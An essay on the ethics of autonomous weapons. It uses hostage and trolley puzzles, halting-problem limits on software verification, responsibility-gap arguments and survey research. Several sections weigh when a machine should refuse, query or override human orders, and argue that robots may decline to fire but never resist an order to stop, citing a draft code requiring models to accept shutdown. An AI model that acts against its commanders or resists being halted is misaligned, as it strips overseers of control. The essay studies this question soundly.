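A weapon could also report its objection and wait for an answer instead of refusing outright. In the hostage puzzle, suppose the robot holds fire while it asks whether the deal is real, and that it can trust the reply. If there is a deal, the gunmen wait and nobody dies. If there isn't, the gunmen kill everyone before the answer arrives with probability r; otherwise, the robot fires and two hostages die. Asking therefore results in (1 − q)(2 + 8r) expected deaths.

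Asking is never worse than simply obeying, because the robot holds fire either way. It is better than firing at once when

r < q/(4(1 − q)).

If q = 0.5 and the risk is below 25 percent, the robot should ask. If q = 0.2, it should ask only if the risk is below about 6 percent. Once q reaches 0.8, asking is at least as good as firing, no matter how large the risk is.

Querying an order helps only if the answer is honest. A bribed commander will confirm his own order, and so will a gang member with a stolen radio, so the robot may need to ask someone else over another channel. Even an honest commander may stop reading the objections if most are false alarms. He might soon press "confirm" by reflex if his robot, like the one above, wrongly queries ten lawful orders for every unlawful one it catches.

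In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss how other machines should handle such disagreements. Their examples include a robot guide dog that won't cross when its blind owner says "go", because a driver is running a red light. They argue that machines should give reasons for refusing, and that users should be able to insist on a task refused as illegal or unethical, after discussing it and accepting liability, but not on one that endangers bystanders.

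These rules don't transfer easily to weapons. If a robot treats everyone it might shoot as a bystander, no commander can overrule its refusal to fire. If it counts only civilians as bystanders, the commander still can't overrule it when it mistakes disguised soldiers for shoppers. Letting the commander overrule it by accepting liability would solve that problem, but one who wants to massacre a village may not care about liability. Requiring a second officer to approve the attack would at least make a massacre harder to order.

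*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that military systems may operate without communications or act faster than a commander can intervene. Someone must therefore choose such a weapon's default response before launch, and holding fire isn't always the safe choice.

### Soldiers as a check on their leaders

A robot that never refuses orders is predictable, but a leader could use it to do things that soldiers would not. In *The Case against Killer Robots (link)*, a commenter notes that many dictators and generals have had their own troops turn on them after ordering a massacre, and worries that this could end if robots came to have more firepower than human soldiers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, in which various military commanders' refusal to follow orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

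This check doesn't require most soldiers to be brave. Suppose a coup needs 50 units, and each unit's commander independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is only about 8 percent. If robots with the same software replace the soldiers, and the software has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 units obey is 95 percent. Real commanders influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but one commander's refusal can also encourage others. Software that reliably refused to take part in coups would be a stronger check than the soldiers, as long as nobody could change it.

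Soldiers can also prevent a disaster when nobody has given a wicked order. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve at least hundreds of missiles, so he broke protocol and didn't pass the report on as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into a rule, but the people who wrote the protocol hadn't. The case isn't entirely reassuring about humans either, since Petrov later said they were lucky he was on shift that night.

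Human soldiers may also choose not to fire when the law would allow it. Shany and Shereshevsky cite George Orwell, who did not shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War partly because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. They worry that autonomous weapons would attack every target the law permits, removing the restraint that soldiers can exercise by choosing not to shoot. They accept that a large reduction in suffering could outweigh this concern, and that designers might be able to build similar restraint into machines. An army can also order its robots to spare people whom the law would allow them to kill, but it would have to decide whom to spare before it knew the circumstances of each encounter.

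A human's freedom to disobey can also do harm, because soldiers can use it to ignore an order to spare prisoners. The best arrangement would keep refusals that protect people and prevent those that endanger them, but a robot can't always tell which effect a refusal would have.

### Refusing to fire and refusing to stop

Companies that make general-purpose AI face a similar problem. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, though the code isn't about controlling weapons and Microsoft hasn't yet trained its models on it. *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the code takes precedence over the policies of the organisation operating the model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Under the code, neither the operator nor the user can make the model help with certain dangerous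 tasks, such as building weapons, but the model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (Reuters) adds that the model must count any violation of the code as a failure, to discourage it from taking dangerous steps to complete a task.

The code therefore distinguishes declining a task from resisting a person who is trying to stop it. An army could adopt the same distinction by building a robot that may refuse an order to fire but never an order to stop. Such a robot could refuse to shoot prisoners, and a commander could still halt it if it began firing on a school bus. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that these systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command, and this design would also fit that principle.

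In the hostage puzzle, this robot would have to hold fire whatever q was. At q = 0.5, obeying would lead to 5 expected deaths instead of 2. A robot that estimated q well and fired when q was below 0.8 would do better. But a robot that is allowed to shoot against orders will also do so when its estimate is badly wrong, and nobody may be able to stop it. For current machines, that danger seems worse than the extra expected deaths from obeying in the puzzle.

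A corrupt commander could exploit the rule that robots never refuse an order to stop. He could order the robots guarding a village to stand down just before a friendly militia arrives to burn it. Human guards might stay and fight, but the robots would let the militia through. Requiring two officers to approve a long stand-down would help, as long as either officer alone could still halt the robots for a few minutes in an emergency.

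### What the soldier knows about the commander

Much of the robot's difficulty with doubtful orders comes from having less context than a soldier. Suppose both start with q = 0.7, based on how often such orders have been right. The soldier then hears on the radio that the gang has asked for a bus, which is six times as likely if there is a deal as if there isn't. His q rises to about 0.93, so he obeys, which leads to about 0.7 expected deaths. A robot that hasn't heard about the bus still has a q of 0.7, so it fires if its rules allow it to, and two hostages die.

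The commander could fix this by giving a reason with the order: "Hold fire. They've agreed to leave on a bus at nine." The robot could then watch for the bus and ask again if the bus hadn't arrived by ten past. A reason would help a human newcomer too, but someone forging an order could also make one up.

More context would not solve the problem of a government that gives unlawful orders. A soldier's reasons for refusing can come from his parents, his religion or friends outside the army, and his government can't easily remove those reasons. A robot's reasons come from rules that the government may be able to rewrite before it gives the order. If parliament or a court held one of the keys needed to change those rules, a president who wanted robots to fire on a crowd couldn't remove their ability to refuse by himself. But needing that key would also delay an urgent correction if the robots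 were refusing to defend the crowd.

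## A choice that no program can always get right

A radio message about the bus would have corrected the robot that was about to fire during the hostage deal. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler, describes a case in which no message would help. The robot has all the relevant information and one of its two options is clearly right, but it still can't be sure of choosing that option. If a human could be sure, the parity argument would fail however good the robot's sensors were.

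### Four trolley cases

Englert and colleagues build up to this case with variations on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a runaway trolley is heading for some children, and the agent can save them only by diverting it toward a group of workmen, so neither option is fully right.

The next two cases have a right option, but the agent can't recognise it. A trolley is rolling harmlessly toward an abandoned track, and a notorious villain stands at the switch, ready to send it toward the workmen. The agent is too far away to do anything except shoot her. In one version, she is having a change of heart and will let the trolley pass. In the other, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. In both versions, shooting her would injure her needlessly, but the agent can't know that. The paper treats a human and a robot as equally stuck in all three cases, which is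 fair if they have the same sensors.

In the last case, the railway has repaired the switch and wants to automate it. The villain, an engineer who says she has reformed, has written the control software and delivers it in person with all of its source code. A guard detains her while checking whether the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working. The guard must keep her in custody if it could, and otherwise release her and let her install it. Nobody is hiding anything, chance plays no part, and the guard can take as long as necessary. But if the guard is a robot, there will always be some software that it misjudges or never finishes judging, however well the robot is programmed.

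### Why no program can predict every other program

The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program and waiting gives us the answer only if the program stops. A program that has run for a year might still stop the next day.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. The argument is short:

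1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, which takes any program and any input and correctly predicts whether the program will stop.
2. We use it to write another program, called Contrary. Given the code of any program, Contrary runs the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the prediction is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
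3. We give Contrary its own code. If the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops.

The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare such a checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author could look up her own book and then do the opposite, which makes the catalogue wrong.

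#### From stopping to switching

The guard wants to know whether the software will ever misdirect a trolley, not whether it will stop. In one version of the case, the engineer even promises that it runs in *linear time*, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. Every run then ends, so the halting problem might seem irrelevant. Englert and colleagues show that it isn't, using what computer scientists call a reduction. They take any program B, together with an input for it, and build switch software around it:

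1. The software receives a series of signals and counts them. Call the number n.
2. It runs the first n steps of B.
3. If B has stopped by then, the software executes an instruction that sends the trolley toward the workmen. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone and stops.

If B stops after five million steps, the software is harmless until someone sends it five million signals. If B never stops, the software is always safe. To always tell whether the deadly instruction would ever run, a robot would therefore have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

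Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that fits the switch. Suppose B searches the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The switch software is safe if the conjecture is true and deadly if it is false, and the robot can read the whole program without learning which.

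### Drones and hijacked convoys

In the paper's military version, computers drive almost all vehicles, which link up by radio to form convoys. Terrorists have tampered with the software and made whole convoys crash, killing hundreds of people. The army sends autonomous drones to land on suspicious cars, buses and lorries and inspect their software. A drone must use deadly force to stop the convoy if, and only if, the software is malicious. By the same proof, no drone can make this decision correctly for every possible program.

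But an army wouldn't normally expect anyone to be right every time. Suppose a convoy carries 30 people, who will all die if the drone attacks, and a crash would kill them and 60 others. If p is the chance that the software will cause a crash, attacking leads to 30 deaths and holding fire leads to 90p deaths on average. If all deaths count equally, the drone should attack when p is above one third. The theorem rules out certainty about every program, but the drone can act well with a reasonable estimate of p.

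The drone could check whether the software is identical to the manufacturer's approved copy, so it may not need to predict the software's behaviour. A mismatch wouldn't prove malice, since the owner might have installed a cheat to get round the speed limit, but the drone could try reloading the approved copy before shooting anyone. Someone would still have to check that the approved copy is safe, but could do so before any passengers are on board.

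### Whether a human guard would do better

The paper includes a version with a human guard but does not make "any claim whatsoever about the behaviour of a human agent". The theorem therefore shows a limit on robots, but to show that humans have an advantage, we would need the further premise that people can recognise safe software in cases where programs can't.

Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines can't reproduce human moral reasoning. Its example is a military drone faced with human shields, and it assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. That may be true, but a programmer could also make a robot always reach a decision by having it stop after ten minutes and act on its best guess. Always reaching the right decision is much harder, and human operators don't always do so.

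The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose went further, arguing that human insight goes beyond any program because people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a formal system can't prove. A central objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) mention in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

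Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result. In its simplest version, the guard trusts a checker that always finishes and never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". Someone writes a program that runs this checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker answers "always stops", and otherwise stops. The checker can't answer "always stops", because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. The guard can therefore work out that the program stops, although the checker can't give that answer.

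This gives the guard an advantage over that checker only if the trust is justified. A second robot that trusted the first could draw the same conclusion, so the advantage isn't specific to humans. If a computer could simulate everything the guard's brain does, Turing's proof would also apply to the guard. If it couldn't, people might have some ability that programs lack, but nobody has shown that they can recognise every safe program. A human guard who received the Goldbach software today would be no more able than the robot to tell whether it was safe.

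### All possible programs and ordinary ones

The theorem concerns all possible programs, and Englert and colleagues accept that the troublesome ones may be rare and artificial. They add that a typical program is surprisingly hard to define.

Pérez-Acle tried one definition by generating 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6 percent were unsafe, meaning they would at some point perform a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Watching for 64 steps missed only two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and 128 steps missed none.

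More realistic programs are also often predictable. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2025 on 2,328 programs from a software-checking competition. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted whether programs would always stop about as well as the best specialised tools. But when they correctly predicted that a program could run forever, they gave a valid proof only about 41 percent of the time. They also did worse on longer programs.

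These results are reassuring if the engineer is honest, but a villain doesn't choose her programs at random. The Michelangelo virus activated only on a particular date, so a test on any other day could have missed it. A robot could find a simple date check by reading the code, but an enemy with a copy of the robot's software could search for malicious code that the robot would miss.

Real computers have finite memory, but that doesn't help much. In principle, a robot could follow a program until the program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. But the number of possible states doubles with each bit of memory, and 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can avoid this exponential growth for every program. Melo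 and colleagues add that the checker would have to be much larger than the computer it was checking.

Englert and colleagues worry that governments will use the theorem to excuse war crimes as unavoidable errors. It would be a poor excuse, because the theorem shows only that a robot must fail on some programs, not that it had to fail on the one in question. The theorem also doesn't apply to errors such as mistaking a school bus for a tank.

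### What a proof costs an innocent programmer

A robot can avoid approving malicious software by rejecting any that lacks a machine-checkable proof of safety. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule for intelligent machines, including weapons. A producer would have to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification before its machine could be approved.

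Checking such a proof can be very fast. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), a computer took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check the proof that came with each small network program. Producing the proofs was the main difficulty, and under this rule the programmer has to do that work.

Proving a program correct used to take a great deal of work. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proofs, or 19 for every line of code. When its developers added one feature, proving the system correct again took about a person-year.

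AI has made this much easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose core has 6,657 lines of code. This took 102 days, including the time spent developing their method. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, but they didn't have to read it because a computer checked it. After each change to the code, an agent could repair the proof within several hours. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, so verification would be useful to an honest programmer too. Although software for a railway switch should be much simpler, 102 days would still be a long time to keep someone in custody.

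Pérez-Acle proves that any rule of this kind rejects infinitely many safe programs, so some innocent programmers would fail however hard they worked. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but nobody can prove it, the switch software based on it is one of these rejected programs. In practice, the engineer could usually rewrite her software to make it easier to prove safe. A railway switch doesn't need to search for prime numbers, and a sensible guard would not try to solve the mathematics before rejecting software that did so.

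The trolley case makes this policy look harsher than it needs to be, because a single verdict determines both whether the railway installs the software and whether the engineer goes free. If the railway rejected the software, an innocent engineer might lose a contract or spend some weeks on extra work. Keeping her locked up until she can prove a theorem would be much worse. The railway could release her and leave the software uninstalled, or install it with a mechanical lock that holds the switch in place while people are working on the other track. The lock would keep the workmen safe even if the software was malicious. Melo and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for AI systems, a filter that checks each output and replaces any that breaks the rules.

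The drones couldn't apply the policy on the road, because rejecting a convoy's software there would mean attacking its passengers. The authorities would have to demand proofs before allowing vehicles to drive themselves.

Even a valid proof covers only what the specification requires. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved limits on what their system may output, but they did not prove that it will output anything. Software that controls a trolley switch could have a similar proof that it never sends a trolley toward the workmen, yet it might still freeze when a trolley is heading for the children.

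### Having the facts and working out what follows

At Endsley's first level of situational awareness, perception, the robot guard is perfect because it can read all the code, but it fails at projection because it can't always work out what the code will do. Pérez-Acle describes this kind of obstacle as "computational, not informational". Better cameras and intelligence reports wouldn't help, because the guard can already observe everything there is to observe.

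The software either will or will not misdirect a trolley at some point, and a guard who knew which would have no dilemma. The guard's difficulty is therefore one of knowing rather than choosing. But the answer follows from facts the guard already has, so an agent can have complete information about a situation and still not know what will happen.

This also happens in more ordinary cases. Suppose a robot medic has 20 casualties to treat, and has accurate figures for how long each will take and how quickly each patient's chances are falling. It could treat them in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> different orders, and checking a billion of these per second would take 77 years. A faster method, which records only the best order for each possible group of patients already treated, needs about 20 million steps and could finish in under a second. But with 60 casualties, even this method would take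 more than 2,000 years at a billion steps per second.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines how such limits affect human and machine morality, and advises developers to aim for the best result that a machine's limited resources allow. For the 60 casualties, that might mean quickly finding an order that saves nearly as many people as the best one would. A human medic would also have to settle for less than the best, because even ten patients can be treated in 3.6 million possible orders, too many for a person to compare.

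## Whether it matters that a machine makes the choice

A robot that sometimes fails to make the best choice may still do exactly what a good soldier would. In the hostage puzzle, suppose the robot and the soldier both put the chance that the man in the room of five is a gunman at 0.8, count killing as no worse than letting die, and shoot him. If he was a hostage, he dies in either case. The robot's dilemma is then no *harder* than the soldier's, because they are equally likely to do the right thing. But many people would say that the robot's shot was *worse*, and that view isn't absurd. If a company dismisses one employee by automated email and another in person, on the same terms, the first may have a complaint that the second doesn't.

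A wrong of this kind needn't affect the robot's choice. Let d be how much worse it is for a machine to kill someone than for a soldier to do it, measured in deaths. Every plan that uses both rounds kills two people, so d adds 2d to each plan and leaves their order unchanged. But d does matter when the army decides whether to send the robot or a soldier. At p = 0.5, finding out who the man is saves an average of 1.5 lives. If only the robot's sensors can reveal this, the army should send the robot if 2d is less than 1.5, which means d is below 0.75. Someone who thinks d is 1 would send the soldier and accept an average of 1.5 more deaths.

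### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The best-known argument against even capable robots concerns what happens after they kill. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft identified the soldiers correctly and had reasons to bomb them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

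This isn't a moral dilemma, since any decent soldier would know not to drop the bomb. Sparrow's question is whom to put on trial, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
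3. The commander can't, because the orders influenced what the weapon did but didn't determine it.
4. The machine can't, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that accepting responsibility for killing our enemies is the least respect we owe them. If nobody does, he says, we treat them like vermin. He adds that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically produce such deaths.

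The argument doesn't cover every autonomous weapon. Sparrow thinks the weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and that the officer who fires such a weapon is responsible. The responsibility gap arises only when a weapon's choices are in some real sense its own. He compares weapons of this kind to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but don't understand enough to be blamed.

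*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, by the philosopher Michael Robillard, argues against this middle category. Robillard thinks it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the decisions aren't genuine, they belong to the people who built and launched the weapon. Children are a difficult case for this view, because a ten-year-old can make a decision without being fully responsible for it. But children have wishes of their own, and it's much less clear that a targeting program does.

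The fourth premise has critics too. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that people could have reasons to punish a sophisticated robot. Sparrow anticipates this objection and replies that docking a robot's wages or switching it off isn't punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that could move us to pity. If it did, he says, it would be a person, and using it in place of a human soldier would still send a person to war.

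### Blame up the chain of command

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that Sparrow's comparison of robots with child soldiers undermines his own position. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for those killings. Someone who gives a dangerous tool to an agent that can't be trusted with it is responsible for the result, just like a parent who lets a learner driver take the car out unsupervised.

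They agree that a responsibility gap can exist in other cases. In 1993, two ten-year-olds in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents couldn't have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But those parents hadn't armed the boys and sent them out to kill, whereas an army that launches a weapon has done something very like that.

Having a human to blame doesn't guarantee a punishment that the victims' families will think adequate. In 2002, an American pilot flying an F-16 at 23,000 feet over Afghanistan saw flashes below and thought insurgents were firing at him. According to Schneier on Security's *History and Ethics of Military Robots*, he dropped a 500-pound bomb without getting the permission he needed. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a night exercise at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar. The bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. The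 pilot blamed the fog of war, but the US Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him less than $6,000.

A Navy officer asked who would have been accountable if an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bomb. It might be the programmers whose software misidentified the target, the squadron commander, the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them. Having several candidates makes the investigation harder, but it doesn't mean that no one is accountable. If the programmers knew that the software confused rifle practice with anti-aircraft fire and didn't report it, they are to blame. If they reported it and the squadron commander launched the aircraft over a training range anyway, the blame is his.

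The pilot's case was simpler because his fault lay in one decision, made when he could have waited. With the autonomous aircraft, the decisions might be spread over two years and a dozen offices, and each person could plausibly say that someone else should have caught the problem. An army can reduce this danger by naming the responsible officer before launch, as in Arkin's design. But it can't make that officer aware of what the aircraft will meet, and awareness is one of Devitt's conditions for responsibility. If the officer took every reasonable precaution and the aircraft still did something nobody could have foreseen, Sparrow is right that blaming the officer would be unfair.

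The soldier in the hostage puzzle can also kill a hostage without being to blame. At p = 0.8, one in five of the men he shoots will be hostages. If 0.8 was a reasonable estimate and shooting was the right choice, neither he nor whoever trained him has done anything wrong. People don't normally say that such deaths mean armies must stop using soldiers.

### Bridges, drugs and acceptable risk

Simpson and Müller defend these blameless deaths by comparing weapons with other things engineers build. A bridge needs only a certain degree of reliability, which they call its *tolerance level*. If the bridge falls in ordinary weather, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overweight lorry is to blame. If it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere.

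If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the company did anything wrong. Autonomous weapons might be similar. Suppose a regulator permits one that attacks one civilian for every hundred enemy fighters. The regulator would be to blame if that standard were too lax, the engineers if the weapon didn't meet it, and the commander if the weapon was used outside the conditions it was designed for. If the regulator had good grounds for the standard and the others did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for a civilian's death, though someone might still owe the family compensation.

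This answers Sparrow's worry about punishment better than his worry about the families. Suppose a weapon is permitted one wrongful attack in a hundred, and seven of its first 200 attacks are wrongful. A weapon that met the standard would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of making that many, so investigators would have good reason to look for a culprit. But they might never be able to tell a particular widow whether her husband's death was one of the two they expected or one of the other five.

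Simpson and Müller think the central question is whether the risk is fair, and they illustrate it with a population of 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Change to people's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| No change | 40 |
| Everyone's falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| It falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
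| It disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Everyone's falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

The change that puts a million people in greater danger looks unfair, even though it saves more lives than halving everyone's risk. The change that makes 10 million people completely safe is unequal but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could have a similar effect, because the attacking army's soldiers would be out of danger and enemy civilians would be safer. Their conditions are that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk is as low as the technology allows.

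In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) objects to using a human army as the baseline for judging the robots, because civilians who prefer the robots are choosing between two dangers that the attacker created. This is a good reply to Simpson and Müller, who compare the weapons to a dam that might burst but still makes a valley safer from floods, since the council that built the dam didn't cause the floods. His objection is weaker when an army is fighting a justified war and would have to send soldiers if it had no robots.

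The comparison also assumes the war would happen anyway. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of war in the next decade, and a war between human armies would wrongly kill one villager in 1,000. Each villager's risk of being wrongly killed is then 1 in 10,000. If robots halve the rate of wrongful killing in a war but make war three times as likely, the risk rises to about 1 in 6,700. Simpson and Müller accept that this kind of objection is serious and don't claim that meeting their two conditions is enough to justify using the weapons.

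### Acting for the right reasons

The responsibility gap matters mainly when something goes wrong. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises an objection that applies even to an entirely lawful killing. This objection would still hold if engineers overcame the paper's other objection, that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules.

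They describe a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the law of war and shoots only legitimate targets, but most of us would still think something was wrong with his killings. If so, it matters why someone kills as well as whom. A soldier who shoots a gunman to save hostages has a good reason. A machine can't kill for that reason, the argument goes, because it has no reasons of its own, or at least no moral ones.

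But the racist's killings are disturbing because of his hatred, and a robot has none. The example shows that a bad reason can make a killing worse. It would take a further argument to show that having no reason does too. Nobody objects when a lock on a railway switch saves workmen, even though the lock doesn't care about them.

A more basic reply is that the reasons that count are those of the people who send the robot, since on Robillard's view its "decisions" are really theirs. An officer who sends it into the building to save the hostages has the same good reason as the soldier. Purves and his co-authors could answer that the officer had no reason to kill this particular man, whom he had never heard of. But the same is true of an artillery officer who shells an enemy position without knowing who is in it.

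Even if the argument succeeds, it gives only one reason against using such weapons, and other reasons can outweigh it. For example, if the racist were the only marksman good enough to save the hostages, few of the hostages would want the army not to send him.

### Respect and dignity

Sparrow's later argument, which is about the person who dies, starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must do to them as persons, with an attitude they could recognise as directed at them. A soldier can meet this standard while shooting at an enemy, because he aims at the man who is fighting him and would spare an army cook. When a robot selects the target, nobody seems to direct such an attitude at the person who dies.

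Sparrow himself sees the weakness of this argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If the missile officer can respect the people he kills, then presumably the officer who launches the robot can too.

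Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. What counts as desecrating a corpse depends partly on custom, yet desecration is still wrong because of the contempt it expresses. He argues that public revulsion at killer robots is similarly evidence that using them expresses contempt for the people they kill, and that this is enough to justify a ban.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who helped make the argument about reasons, reject this one. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), they call the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Simpson and Müller add that conventions change. Artillery once seemed an unchivalrous way to kill people, and hardly anyone thinks so now. They expect people's horror at killer robots to fade as robots become a normal part of life.

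A convention can still make something insulting while it lasts. If Sparrow is right about current attitudes, d is above zero now and might shrink later. But d is unlikely to be very large. If a family's daughter died because the army sent a less capable soldier, it would hardly console them to learn that this had spared the gunman an insult.

Other critics object that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) examines several versions of this objection in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. One is that a person should apply their mind to every decision to kill, because a machine can't understand the value of a life. Another is that someone facing a machine can't appeal to its humanity and ask for mercy. Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons and agrees that they violate dignity, but she doesn't think this is the best argument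 against them. People disagree about what dignity is, and other weapons violate it too. For example, nobody can plead with a missile, even if a person launched it.

She is more convinced by the argument that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge what an attack is worth. If she is right, these limits make the robot's dilemma harder, so the argument doesn't apply to a robot that would choose exactly as the soldier does.

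In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Michael Haiden (2025) tries to identify the concern behind the dignity argument. He imagines a machine that would put itself at great risk to preserve life and would kill only to protect people. Critics would probably still object to it. Haiden concludes that they must be objecting to the machine's lack of consciousness rather than to any thoughtlessness, since it can't feel the weight of taking a life even though it can calculate that life's value.

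He then tests several explanations of why that would violate the victim's dignity:

- Commanders may come to think of their enemies as vermin if killing them takes only a button. Haiden considers this speculative, and thinks they could guard against it by counting and justifying every death.
- The victim can't plead for mercy. But a machine could reliably stop firing when people throw down their weapons, whereas human captors sometimes torture or kill prisoners.
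- The people who launch the weapon lose the chance to make a moral decision. Haiden replies that launching it is a moral decision.
- Using the weapon signals disrespect. Haiden takes this most seriously, and compares it to a newspaper that sends a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist may well feel slighted, but might also be pleased if the critic is widely read and could help his career.

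He concludes that none of these shows that a killing by a machine *necessarily* violates dignity. This seems right, though a critic could reply that someone ought to have to live with having killed a person. The officer who launched the weapon can do that, but only if the army tells the officer whom the weapon killed.

Haiden also mentions a ruling that shows how differently people use the word "dignity". Germany's constitutional court decided that the armed forces may not shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists have hijacked, even to save people on the ground, because that would use the passengers as a means of protecting others. This strong claim about dignity applies just as much to a human fighter pilot as to a robot.

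### How people judge the same choice

Several of these arguments depend on what people think. Sparrow relies on public revulsion, and he wrote in 2007 that we typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Psychologists have tested such claims by describing the same act to different people and changing only who performs it.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz ran three surveys about a military dilemma. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence that could either launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Of those who read about the artificial intelligence, 72 percent were comfortable judging it morally, compared with only 51 percent of those who read about the autonomous drone.

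Among the participants who accepted the question, more than 80 percent thought the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human pilot or a machine. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the choice made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. Malle and his colleagues explain that people see a pilot who launches as having the support of superiors in the chain of command, and are less inclined to excuse a machine in that way.

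Those 80 percent figures leave out everyone who found the question inappropriate. Of the people who read about the drone, 51 percent were willing to judge it. If just over 80 percent of that group wanted it to launch, they make up about 41 percent of all who read about it. Those who declined to judge may have had no view about the strike, or they may have thought that no drone should be making the decision. A researcher would need to ask them to find out whether the public accepts such weapons.

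Malle and Scheutz (2021) similarly conclude in their review of this research, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, that people apply the same norms to human and artificial agents when asked what each should do. But in a 2015 experiment by Malle and other colleagues, participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed it more than a human if it didn't. The details of the story evidently matter, so a result about a runaway train may not hold for a missile strike.

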